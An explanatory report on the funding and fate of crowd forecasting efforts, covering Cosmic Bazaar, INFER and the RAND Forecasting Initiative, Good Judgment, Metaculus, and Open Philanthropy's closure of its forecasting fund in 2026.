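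In the British forecasting site's first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023), an American public forecasting site that was about to run joint questions with it.

Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States, but their evidence is mostly about participation. Their figures cover forecasters and departments but don't measure how often British ministers or analysts used the results. The American market also attracted many participants, with more than twice as many users as Cosmic Bazaar. Getting officials to make forecasts seems to be the easy part, since many enjoy it.

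Cosmic Bazaar did have a clearer owner than the American market. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who is responsible for standards of intelligence analysis across the British government, runs it as a working tool. The American market began with a similar office as a partner but depended on a research agency to keep it running. The British site also includes allies and relies on unclassified material, which largely matches what Samotin's interviewees wanted. All of them favoured inviting allies. Of the 18 with an opinion on secrecy, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, three wanted only a classified one and six wanted both.

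It is unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar still operates. The joint questions with INFER, on biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet, closed on 1 January 2024. In August 2024, the Cabinet Office was looking for a crowd forecasting platform, possibly to continue or replace Cosmic Bazaar.

### A second attempt, then cuts

In autumn 2021, a year after the American market's funding expired, the National Intelligence Council announced that it would try again. INFER, the first of three planned platforms, opened to the public in February 2022. The other two, for government staff, were due later that year. People interviewed around that time put the chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years at 74% on average. Their forecasts will be hard to score because nobody wrote down what would count as adoption.

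Since then, the most obvious office to run such a platform has shrunk. When Samotin and colleagues asked which part of government should run one, the most common answers were the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ten people) and the National Intelligence Council within it (eight). In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to cut nearly half of the office's staff. *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* (Peterson, 2025) reports that the office had grown to nearly 1,850 employees and that officials expected the cuts to save more than $700 million a year. In July 2026 an acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30% reduction (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). If the office made the first cut in full and the second applied to the remaining staff, it would now have about 650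 people, the limit that Senator Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed in a bill (Defense One, 2025).

The Council survived and took over work from some of the centres that Gabbard reduced. But she eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, which published the long-range assessment *Global Trends* every four years and would have been a natural user of forecasts. NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She's Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office's Staff* quotes her office's explanation that the draft 2025 edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. Whether or not that was fair, the remaining staff now have another reason to avoid putting their names to uncomfortable forecasts. An anonymous crowd forecast might protect individual analysts, but it would not protect the office that published it.

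IARPA is still operating, and *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) describes a new scheme to make it simpler and faster for the government to buy emerging technology. Faster purchasing could help some projects get from research into use, but the prediction market was already built and running when it closed, and it needed an agency that wanted to keep it.

Outside researchers still make the case for forecasting. In May 2026, the RAND paper *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) made a more modest proposal than a new market or platform. It advises intelligence analysts to use probabilities and well-defined questions within methods they already know, such as scenario planning and exercises in which a "red team" argues the adversary's side.

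## Could the tournaments continue outside government?

When IARPA's contracts with the Good Judgment Project ended in 2015, the project's leaders started a company, Good Judgment Inc., which still sells forecasts and runs a free forecasting site. Two universities and then RAND, a non-profit research institute, also tried to keep public tournaments going by running a forecasting site on technology and security. Many of its questions came from US officials, and a large charitable grant helped fund it for a time. The site opened at Georgetown University in 2020, changed its operator and name twice, and had closed by August 2026.

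### How a company pays for a free site

Good Judgment Inc.'s early clients included sports teams, multinational corporations, oil-producing countries and foreign governments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are You a Super Forecaster*. Because the company could keep these clients' forecasts private, it largely avoided the free-rider problem.

The company also sells a subscription called FutureFirst. According to Good Judgment's *Make better decisions with FutureFirst*, subscribers can see all the superforecasters' probabilities, with daily updates and commentary, and can propose their own questions. Organisations that want to forecast for themselves can buy training, from two-hour lectures to full-day workshops, or use a private version of the company's platform.

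Anyone can forecast for free on the company's public site, Good Judgment Open, and read other people's forecasts and reasons. Businesses, charities, governments and media organisations pay the company to sponsor the site's "challenges", which are sets of questions on one theme. An early challenge covered Donald Trump's first 100 days as president.

The free site also helps the company find new superforecasters. Good Judgment told GiveWell that its superforecasters came from the top 1–2% of more than 100,000 people who had taken part in the government project or in Good Judgment Open. The company has nearly 200 of them, or about one for every 500 participants, so it needs a very large crowd to find them. A free website is a cheap way to attract that crowd, so the company has a commercial reason to keep the site open even when sponsors are scarce. But it usually sells the superforecasters'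 work, and readers who don't pay mostly get the ordinary crowd's forecasts.

Good Judgment says that in 2024 clients and subscribers put 151 questions to its superforecasters, and that 1,132 questions were open across all its platforms. Most of the others were probably on the free site, though the total may include some on clients' private platforms. If each of the 151 had cost $24,000, as GiveWell's did, they would have brought in about $3.6 million. The real figure is probably lower, because some came from subscribers. Good Judgment is a private company and does not have to publish its accounts, so outsiders can't easily tell whether sponsors cover the cost of the free site or the paid work subsidises it.

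The company also gives away a few superforecasts for publicity. For *The Economist*'s annual guide *The World Ahead 2026*, its superforecasters estimated the chances of an in-orbit fuel transfer between two Starship spacecraft and of various results in the US midterm elections (Good Judgment, *What the “superforecasters” predict for major events in 2026*).

Good Judgment was still in business in 2026, but its main product now has much cheaper competitors. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, whereas hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. This could hurt the free site too, because the company has less reason to run a website that finds exceptional human forecasters if clients stop paying for them.

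### What GiveWell bought

In 2025, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy paid $144,000 for forecasts of six quantities. Four were US budgets for fiscal year 2026 relative to 2024: total foreign aid, total global health, HIV and malaria. The other two were the amounts that Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria would raise in their next funding rounds.

The 25 superforecasters first posted their own forecasts and comments on a closed platform, then discussed their reasons, the risks that might change their minds and the sources they relied on. Good Judgment's staff used ChatGPT to help turn this material into a report, which human editors revised. The report gives a spread of probabilities for each question. For US global health funding, for example, the probabilities are 5% for a budget below 10% of the 2024 level, 15% for 10–40%, 37% for 40–70%,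 40% for 70–100%, and 3% for an increase. The report also describes earlier attempts at deep cuts, during which Congress had often restored much of the money.

GiveWell wanted to know how much money would be spent, which could be less than the budget because the administration was cancelling programmes that Congress had already funded. The superforecasters therefore also estimated the share of the budget that would be spent. Their median forecasts were a budget of 65% of the 2024 level, with 80% of it spent, and GiveWell multiplied the two to get 52%. It also multiplied both ends of the forecasters' budget range, 22% to 91%, by 80% to get a range of 18% to 73%. GiveWell acknowledges that this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the 80% as certain. A paying client can ask for an extra estimate when the original question doesn't cover what it needs, but a reader of a public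 site usually has to rely on the question as written.

The superforecasters and GiveWell's outside experts agreed about total US health spending, but they disagreed about the two international funds:

| Source of forecast | Global Fund, share of its $18 billion request | Gavi, share of its target |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | 59% | 71% |
| GiveWell staff | 66% | 71% |
| Superforecasters | 83% | 92% |
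| Metaculus volunteers | 79% | 96% |
| Forecasts made with the AI model Claude | 82% | 78% |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for the Global Fund differed by about $4.4 billion. A charity deciding how much of a shortfall it might need to fill could have acted differently depending on which group it believed, so these forecasts were potentially more useful than the one for total US spending. But GiveWell could have obtained a similar central estimate for the Global Fund almost free from five Metaculus volunteers or its experiment with Claude. The free forecasts did not always match the paid ones. Four Metaculus volunteers expected total US health spending in 2026 to be 71% of its 2024 level, while the superforecasters expected 52%.

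Almost all of the funded work became public. GiveWell published the full report and its comparison of the different forecasts, and Good Judgment put the forecasts on its website with a dashboard that tracked expected health aid. Good Judgment kept the full discussion and the individual forecasts on its closed platform. A drug company that had ordered the same work might well have kept all of it private.

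GiveWell and Open Philanthropy bought the forecasts through a service contract rather than giving Good Judgment a grant, probably because they needed answers to particular questions within weeks. Good Judgment is also a business, and foundations buy services from businesses more often than they give them grants. A grant supports an organisation's wider work and usually leaves it some freedom in how to do it, but this contract required Good Judgment to deliver six forecasts and did not make the clients responsible for keeping the company or its free site going.

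Contracts like this make it hard to add up what charities have spent on forecasting. On its page about the bird flu contract, Open Philanthropy says that it does not typically publish contractor agreements. Its three published contracts with Good Judgment and the GiveWell purchase come to $600,500 between March 2020 and March 2025, or about $120,000 a year. That could not have supported the company by itself, even with a few more unpublished contracts.

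### From Foretell to INFER

The site that later closed began as Foretell, a pilot run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) describes a way to connect precise, narrow questions with the broad ones policymakers ask.

CSET's researchers started with a scenario, a broad claim about the world three to seven years ahead, such as a new cold war between the United States and China. They then looked for signs that the world was moving towards it, such as rising tension between the two countries. Finally, they had the crowd forecast only things that could be measured within three to 18 months, such as the total value of US–China trade by the end of 2020 or whether there would be a military clash in the South China Sea by September 2020.

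The weak point is inferring the scenario from the measurements. A pandemic could reduce trade between the two countries even if their governments were getting on better. CSET recognised that no single measurement could capture a trend and recommended using several for each trend. But someone still had to judge how much evidence accurate short-term forecasts provided about a possible cold war, and the forecasters' scores did not test that judgment.

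CSET paid for the pilot, and more than 2,000 people had taken part by January 2022, when it became part of a larger programme, Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk (INFER). The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a government-funded laboratory at the University of Maryland, took over as host. It ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, the company that built the site and operated it under all three names.

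The change was meant to bring forecasters closer to decision-makers. In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, Russell (2022), writing as ARLIS's chief scientist, told forecasters that government policymakers would now define the questions and that the answers would directly support decisions about policy and resources.

Open Philanthropy paid for this. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $7,993,780 for ARLIS's "Forecasting Platforms" in September 2021. That is more than 17 times the total of Open Philanthropy's three published contracts with Good Judgment. The site published 409 questions in total, including those from before and after INFER. Spread over all of them, the grant comes to about $19,500 a question, not far below Good Judgment's price to GiveWell. This comparison is rough. INFER itself published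 fewer than 409 questions, so its cost per question would be higher, but some of the grant may have gone towards sites for government staff.

INFER did much of the supporting work that prediction markets inside the government had lacked. Its staff held workshops where officials and outside experts broke broad concerns into questions that a crowd could forecast. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) describes workshops on Iran's nuclear programme and Iran's influence over armed groups, and similar work on threats to the supply of computer chips. Analysts then received regular reports on how the forecasts were changing. INFER also paid 85 "Pro Forecasters" from 26 countries.

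The plan for two more sites inside the government seems to have stalled. When RAND took over in 2024, it described classified sites in its announcement only as something INFER had hoped to add. So government users were apparently still relying on an outside crowd with no access to secret information, which limited how far the programme could replace the intelligence agencies' closed market.

### RAND takes over

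In December 2023, INFER's staff were looking forward to a third season and hoping for closer ties with particular government offices. Less than two months later, INFER became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Its stated aim was to become "the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy-relevant questions" (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). The announcement presents RAND's experience in policy research as an advantage but does not explain why the programme left Maryland or name a new funder.

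The announcement calls Open Philanthropy's grant "seed funding", which normally means money to start a project that others will later fund. The grant was more than two years old by then, so it may have been running out. RAND was a natural new home for INFER because its researchers already worked for the officials INFER wanted to reach. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, already supported forecasting, though his part in the move, if any, is not public.

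RAND's researchers became important users of the forecasts. They asked the crowd about Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 elections, China's ability to make advanced chipmaking tools, and security in Africa. A government client asked about economic crises, conflict in Syria, and Chinese actions in the South China Sea. RAND also hired six of the best forecasters to work directly with its analysts. The analysts could learn forecasting from them and teach them about the subject in return.

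It is hard to find a decision that these forecasts changed. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) describes who received forecasts much better than what anyone did with them. Most of the benefits it describes had yet to happen. The team on Africa planned to use the forecasts in later commentaries, and those working on chipmaking expected them to help inform policy proposals. However, the initiative had been at RAND for only a few months, and some government users may not have wanted publicity.

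The site published slightly more questions in its first year under RAND, but other signs of activity fell:

| | INFER, 2023 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 115 | 124 |
| Pro Forecasters | 85 | 50 |
| Countries represented | 85 | 66 |
| Share of forecasters on a team | 54% | 43% |
| Upvotes on comments | More than 9,000 | 4,943 |

Some of the fall may have been deliberate, since a smaller group of professionals could have been cheaper and just as accurate. The remaining professionals consistently beat the wider crowd during 2024. But the drop in countries and upvotes suggests that the public was also taking less interest.

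The site may have struggled to attract new forecasters for longer than that. It had 3,433 by the end, and Russell had already counted more than 2,000 when Foretell became INFER. If both figures count people in the same way, the site attracted well over half of its forecasters during the pilot, in its first 20 months, and fewer than 1,500 in about four years under the two later hosts.

### Why did it close?

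In a May 2025 brochure, RAND repeated its ambition to lead the world, described the initiative as a centre for methods within its division for global and emerging risks, and praised its "state-of-the-art forecasting platform" (RAND, 2025). Around the end of the year, when staff interviewed a successful forecaster for RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, they were apparently still working out how to recruit and train forecasters across RAND. The platform was gone by August 2026.

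RAND does not seem to have explained the closure publicly. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's farewell page says that the programme "has concluded" but gives no date or reason.

Lost funding is the most plausible explanation. RAND does most of its research for clients, and the initiative's plans for 2025 depended on more work for its research teams and "government sponsors". The office that oversees the US intelligence agencies began making deep staff cuts that August, and Open Philanthropy has closed its forecasting fund. Either change could have made it harder to pay for the site, but neither proves that the initiative lost a particular contract or grant. RAND may instead have decided to spend its own money on something else.

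AI may have contributed, since a research institute could now use it to get many forecasts without recruiting a crowd. RAND is still interested in forecasting, as the May 2026 paper by Stebbins and colleagues shows, but an institute can promote forecasting methods without paying for a public website.

From 2022, policymakers chose many of the site's questions, and staff worked with them to connect the answers to larger concerns. The site still closed, which fits poorly with the theory that forecasting sites fail because their questions don't interest officials. Involving policymakers may have made the forecasts more useful, but it did not guarantee that any of those officials would have a budget for the site or would defend it when money was short.

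Good Judgment's income comes from many buyers, so it can lose one and continue. The RAND site's budget depended on whichever institution was hosting it, and that institution could close it with a single decision. Relying on buyers, however, limits what the public can see, because subscribers and clients pay partly for exclusive access. INFER and RAND could publish forecasts on Iran or Chinese chips without first finding a customer willing to share them.

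### What the archive keeps

RAND left a read-only archive, which it describes as permanent. Over seven seasons, forecasters submitted 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions. For each of the 298 questions the organisers scored, the archive shows how it was resolved and how the crowd's combined forecast changed while it was open. This is enough to check the crowd's calibration, or to see how early it noticed that an event was likely.

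The other 111 questions, about 27% of the total, have no score. Some may have had deadlines after the site closed, and the organisers may have withdrawn others. If many were long-term questions, the closure removed some of the forecasts that would have been most useful for testing how far ahead a crowd can forecast.

Visitors can no longer read comments, and the archive does not appear to include the 183,752 written reasons that forecasters gave, about nine for every ten forecasts. Readers can see, for instance, how the crowd's estimate changed on the question about Chinese ships opening fire in the South China Sea, but not what evidence changed people's minds. Those reasons might have been more useful to an analyst than the final probability.

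The archive also lacks the individual forecasts, so outside researchers cannot use it to test new ways of combining them. They can still do this with the Good Judgment Project's data. RAND or Cultivate Labs may have kept a private copy of the missing data, and publishing it without usernames would cost far less than running the site did.

The archive still ranks forecasters by username, for each season and for all seasons combined, and shows how their accuracy compared with the crowd's. A forecaster near the top can use this as evidence of skill when applying to another site or to a company such as Good Judgment. But the teams and the paid professional group had no more questions to work on together, and another organisation that wanted the same crowd would have to recruit it again.

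## How has Metaculus been paid for?

Metaculus publishes most of its forecasts for free, as the RAND site did, but it is a company with no university or research institute backing it. Since 2019 it has received about $12.2 million in known grants, roughly 97% of it from Open Philanthropy. The site was still running in December 2026, more than two years after the last large grant. By then the company was also selling forecasts, software and tournaments to companies and public agencies.

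### Scores instead of money

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded Metaculus in November 2015, according to EA Forum's *Metaculus*, and the site opened the following year. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of technologies such as AI.

Metaculus is a prediction poll where forecasters never stake money. They compete for places on leaderboards, yearly medals and, in some tournaments, cash prizes. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* compares them to Wikipedia editors, who enjoy adding to a shared resource. Medals earn points towards a forecaster's rank, with ten for a gold, four for a silver and one for a bronze. The points halve every year, so after three years a gold counts for little more than a new bronze, and people have to keep forecasting to stay near the top.

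Anyone can see the crowd's combined forecast, the Community Prediction, once a question has been open for a while. Metaculus hides it at first so that the earliest forecasts don't sway the later ones. To calculate it, the site keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and takes a weighted median in which the nth forecast has the weight

e^(√n)

On a question with 100 forecasters, the newest forecast carries about 5% of the total weight, and the newest 12 together carry about half. Roughly a dozen people therefore have to change their minds to move the prediction far, and one person's wild guess can hardly move it.

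By default, a forecast lapses after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. A forecaster on a ten-year question therefore has to come back every year. The rule clears out stale forecasts, but it also means Metaculus has to keep volunteers interested for as long as its questions last.

For several years the site calculated a second figure, which gave more weight to forecasters with good records and tried to correct their habitual errors. This hardly improved accuracy. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for this version and 0.108 for the Community Prediction. The company retired the second figure in November 2024. The Good Judgment Project's own formula improved accuracy far more, but it was compared with a plain average, whereas Metaculus's weighted median already gives more weight to recent forecasts.

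### Where the grants came from

Open Philanthropy listed five awards to Metaculus up to late 2025. According to EA Forum, Metaculus also received money from Effective Altruism Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which ways of helping others do the most good.

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 |
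| 2021 | Effective Altruism Funds | Just over $300,000 |
| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,500,000 |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000,000 |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,750,000 |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $532,400 |

The first award was a contract for work on forecasting the future of machine learning. The three largest grants, about 92% of the total, funded the site itself. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* says the first of these, for $5.5 million, would give Open Philanthropy, its grantees and others better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* and Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* justify the next two grants on the grounds that better forecasts are valuable in the foundation's own fields, such as AI and pandemic preparedness.

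According to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments*, the $532,400 was for contests between people and AI language models. Metaculus offered $120,000 in prizes for the first year of these contests. Even if the grant covered all the prizes, more than three-quarters of it was left for staff and other costs. Open Philanthropy also gave Hypermind a $121,124 contract to work with Metaculus on a tournament about AI development, but that money went to Hypermind and is not in the table.

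Metaculus has received about one and a half times as much from Open Philanthropy as the University of Maryland did for INFER, and it has produced far more questions. Metaculus counts more than 11,000 resolved questions, or about $1,100 in known grants per question, compared with about $19,500 per question on the site that RAND closed. The gap is partly because INFER's staff held workshops with officials to develop questions, while Metaculus relies on users to propose many of its questions. The $1,100 also excludes any money Metaculus earned from clients or received from donors who have not published their gifts.

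That other income is the main thing missing from the public record. If Metaculus has earned $3 million from clients, for example, Open Philanthropy's share of its total income would be about 78% instead of 97%. The share would fall below half only if Metaculus had received nearly $12 million from other sources. The known grants also don't show who covered the site's costs before 2019.

Open Philanthropy's large grants came about a year apart and then stopped. If Metaculus had spent all of the 2022 and 2023 grants by April 2024, it would have been spending about $370,000 a month. At that rate, the $2.75 million would have lasted less than eight months. Metaculus has presumably since cut its spending, held some money back or earned more from clients. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, closed its forecasting fund in March 2026, though it still makes some forecasting grants through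 other funds.

### A company with a public purpose

Shortly after the $5.5 million grant, Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, an American type of for-profit company whose charter commits it to stated public aims. Its directors have to weigh those aims against the owners' financial interests.

Gaia Dempsey, then the chief executive, announced three commitments, which are still on Metaculus's site. The company would help the forecasting and forecasting research communities grow, inform the decisions of organisations that serve the public good, and give the public more access to forecasts of public interest. Metaculus could probably meet these commitments in many ways, because they do not specify, for instance, how many forecasts must be free or what should happen to the site if money runs short.

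The company also promised to report on the charter's commitments every year, but it does not seem to have published regular reports on them. It has published general updates. Its review of 2022 described its new legal form and its grant, and Metaculus (2025) summarised its work from mid-2024 to early February 2025.

The new form suited a company that depended on both volunteers and clients. Volunteers might object to working for free if the owners could keep all the benefits, and the charter gave them some reassurance. Metaculus could also keep selling services, which it would need to do if its grants ended. But the charter didn't bring in any money, and Metaculus was expanding quickly.

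In July 2022 Metaculus advertised for a chief of staff, a chief technology officer, a head of AI forecasting and two people to run forecasting programmes, one of whom would manage projects for government partners. It also recruited more than 30 candidates for a team of professional forecasters after Russia invaded Ukraine. It is hard to pay salaries from grants that arrive one at a time, so this growth made other income more important.

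### Free software and paid services

By 2024 the site's code was old, and Metaculus rewrote nearly all of it. Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus said the company wanted to try new features quickly and make the software open source, meaning that anyone could inspect, copy and change it. Metaculus released the code that October. By the following February, a third of the code's contributors were outsiders, and a dozen organisations had made their own copies.

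If Metaculus closed, another group could run its software without paying to develop it again. The group would still have to recruit forecasters and write and resolve questions, and that work is harder to replace than the software, as the end of the RAND site showed.

Making its code open source could also reduce Metaculus's sales. It charges organisations monthly or yearly for private instances, which are versions of the site for their own staff. A customer with its own programmers could now set one up from the free code, so Metaculus is mostly selling convenience and advice, much as other companies do with open-source software.

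Its other main services are tournaments and professional forecasters. In a tournament, a sponsor describes its problem and Metaculus writes a set of questions for the crowd. The best-known commercial sponsor is the hedge fund Bridgewater, which uses the tournaments to find people to hire. More than 17,000 people registered for the 2025 tournament, but Metaculus counts 3,348 participants, so perhaps only one in five registrants made a forecast. The tournament had 46 questions and offered $25,000 in prize money.

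Bridgewater had a reason to pay for the contest even though other people could read the forecasts, because it also got job candidates whose forecasting skill had been tested. This is one way around the free-rider problem, but it works only for sponsors who want something from the contest that they don't have to share.

Metaculus's professional forecasters, called Pros, give clients probabilities with written reasons. To qualify, they normally need forecasts on at least 75 resolved questions, at least a year's experience and a record of clear comments. Like Good Judgment, Metaculus finds most of them through its free site. They can work on public or private questions.

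The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has been an important partner. Its outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season was its first to include probabilities from a forecasting crowd. Eight Pros also forecast the spread of respiratory diseases and bird flu, and the CDC received monthly reports. Metaculus also published the Pros' forecasts, so the public got most of the benefit of this work.

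Virginia's health department used Metaculus forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Metaculus reports that officials brought the forecasts into planning sessions and shared them with local health staff, epidemiologists and the governor's office. This is better evidence of use than exists for most projects in this history, but it doesn't show that the forecasts changed any decision.

Grants were far larger than the income Metaculus could easily earn from selling forecasts. Good Judgment charged GiveWell $24,000 a question. At that price, Metaculus would have to sell 125 questions a year to replace its 2023 grant. That is close to the 151 questions that Good Judgment's clients and subscribers asked in 2024, and Good Judgment had been selling forecasts for much longer. In September 2025 Metaculus advertised for a head of consulting services, which suggests it wanted to sell more.

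AI companies have also become customers and donors. Metaculus offers to test clients' AI models on forecasting questions and to run public or private tournaments for automated forecasters. It also covers some contestants' computing costs with donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but those donations don't pay the salaries of people who write and resolve questions.

Metaculus was still active in late 2026. Its autumn cup, running from 28 August to 1 January, offered $5,000 in prizes and another $2,500 if the crowd beat Kiko Llaneras, a journalist at the Spanish newspaper *El País*. On 1 December it released the results of its latest contest between people and AI, which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) summarised. Metaculus's income and staff numbers for the year don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether sales now cover its costs.

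### Who chooses the questions?

Metaculus's moderators give priority to users' question proposals about science, technology, effective altruism, AI, health and geopolitics. They reject questions about when a particular person will die and questions that could reward someone for causing harm, even though nobody stakes money on Metaculus. Both rules would have excluded the contract on Yasser Arafat's assassination that appeared in the Policy Analysis Market's sample screen.

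When Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, it named biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI as its four main areas, and announced a special team for AI. These priorities overlap heavily with those of Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, which wanted better planning for AI and engineered diseases. But one of the site's founders had helped start an institute concerned with AI years earlier, and effective altruists were already keen forecasters. The foundation may have supported Metaculus because it was already asking questions the foundation cared about, and the money then made it easier to ask more of them. The public record doesn't show that the foundation chose individual questions on the main site.

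Forecasters' attention is probably a tighter limit than money. Metaculus says its moderators approve only as many questions as the community can give proper attention to. This helps explain Alexander's complaint that the site covers only a small sample of general-interest questions. A health official who needs a forecast for one county might find nothing relevant, and few volunteers would answer if the official posted a question. GiveWell had this problem with its questions about aid budgets.

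Chevalier wrote in 2024 that even accurate, well-explained forecasts don't matter if they answer the wrong questions. One test of a question was whether "a definite answer" would "actually change anyone's mind". Chevalier wanted forecasters and decision-makers to write questions together, and proposed indexes for broad questions such as whether the European Union will be thriving in 2030. An index combines several precise forecasts into one number, giving each a weight and specifying whether a higher forecast raises or lowers the total. Like CSET's scenarios, an index depends on someone's judgment about what the measurements mean, and forecasters' scores don't show whether the weights are right.

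Another proposal was to ask what would follow from a decision, such as what British GDP would be in 2030 if the country voted to leave the EU. The answers can mislead for the same reason as the Policy Analysis Market's combinations, since Britain might be more likely to vote to leave if its economy was already in trouble. Chevalier suggested asking people directly how much difference the decision would make, but nobody could score those answers because only one of the two futures would happen.

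Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave its users much more control than Metaculus did. Anyone could open a market on almost anything, including their personal life, and the person who wrote the question usually also decided how it resolved. Manifold could therefore cover many subjects that Metaculus's moderators would never have approved, but its rules were less consistent. It took both investment and grants. In 2024 it began a sweepstakes in which traders could win cash, but it dropped this in 2025 and went back to play money. Investors need a site like this to grow, which favours questions that many people enjoy trading over dull ones that matter to a few officials.

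Sponsors have the most direct influence in tournaments. For one tournament based on statistics from the website Our World in Data, Metaculus and the project's funders chose the measures together, and the dates reflected what the sponsors most wanted to know. Forecasters gave values for 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years after 2022. The last questions are due to resolve in 2122, when someone will have to look up the answers.

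## Why did the main philanthropic funder close its forecasting fund?

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest known charitable funder of forecasting. It had made more than $44 million in forecasting grants by late 2025, but it closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 and does not seem to have published a reason. Soon afterwards, a former top trader on Manifold argued that charities should stop funding forecasting altogether. Several people who make their living from forecasting replied, and some partly agreed.

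### How one foundation came to pay for so much

Open Philanthropy first wanted help with its own predictions. *A conversation with Philip Tetlock* (2016) records its staff asking Tetlock how to improve their internal forecasting. The Good Judgment Project had ended, and Tetlock was looking for money for two new projects. The foundation gave $500,000 in the month of that conversation. Good Ventures' *UPenn — Philip Tetlock’s Forecasting Project* lists another $1.55 million in July 2017 for "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster", a system to reward careful reasoning in policy debates and forecasting exercises.

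The grants grew much larger after 2020. The biggest recipient was the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that Tetlock, Josh Rosenberg and others founded to study forecasting methods and apply them to policy. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* records $6.3 million over three years from December 2022, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records $10.1 million over three years from February 2025.

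| Recipient | Known awards | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | $18.2 million | Research on methods, expert panels, forecasts of extreme risks |
| Metaculus | $11.9 million | Running and improving its site |
| University of Maryland (INFER) | $8.0 million | Forecasts for US policymakers |
| Tetlock's projects at the University of Pennsylvania | $2.1 million | Research on forecasting and reasoning |

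About $1.5 million of FRI's money came from the foundation's budget for AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes the largest of these grants, $1,071,000 for a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Tripwire Capability Evaluations* describes another, $358,850 for work on "tripwire" tests, which would show that an AI system had reached a worrying level of ability.

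Until 2023 the foundation's AI governance team handled forecasting grants as a sideline. In *New Grantmaking Program* (2024), Benjamin Tereick, who led the forecasting work, announced that forecasting had become a focus area of its own, with two full-time staff. He wanted to fund accurate forecasts that could plausibly influence important decisions, and to get more decision-makers to use them. He admitted that the team did not yet know which kinds of project were most promising.

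In spring 2024, Open Philanthropy counted 22 forecasting grants worth over $26 million. Its *Forecasting* later listed 31 grants worth over $44 million. FRI's 2025 funding made up more than half of the increase.

### What ended in March 2026

Coefficient Giving was still planning to expand a few months before the closure. In December 2025, it invited proposals for projects that use AI to improve forecasting and reasoning. According to its *Request for Proposals*, it planned to spend $8–10 million, typically $100,000 to $1 million per project. It wanted programs that forecast, as well as tools that break vague questions into measurable ones and explain a forecast's reasoning to the people using it. It would judge proposals on their chance of success and their possible effect on high-stakes decisions.

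Applications closed on 6 February. On 25 February the foundation announced that it was winding down the fund. It said it would still review the proposals but expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March.

Coefficient Giving says it continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, and names one, Navigating Transformative AI. But it no longer sets money aside for forecasting, so forecasting proposals now have to compete with, for example, AI safety research. FRI's expert panel would fit easily into an AI fund, but a public site with questions on Syria, aid budgets and elections would be harder to fund unless its answers were useful to another of the foundation's funds. FRI's 2025 grants should last until about early 2028 if the foundation keeps to the original term.

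The foundation probably didn't close the fund for lack of money. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the foundation directed over $1 billion in 2025, after increasing its giving by more than 50%. One commenter put the Forecasting Fund's grants that year at $15.9 million, which would be at most 1.6% of the total.

The closure may have been part of a wider reorganisation. During 2025 the foundation also wound down two research teams that worked on broad questions rather than a single cause. One compared ways of reducing global catastrophic risks. Its former leader, David Bernard, wrote that senior staff did not think the team was on track to answer their most important questions or worth its members' time. The forecasting team belonged to the same part of the foundation and did similarly broad work, but Bernard was not writing about it.

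Progress in AI may also have weakened the case for a separate fund. In its call for proposals, the foundation predicted that AI forecasters would soon match or outperform the best superforecasters. But this doesn't explain why the foundation also cut back on AI forecasting projects.

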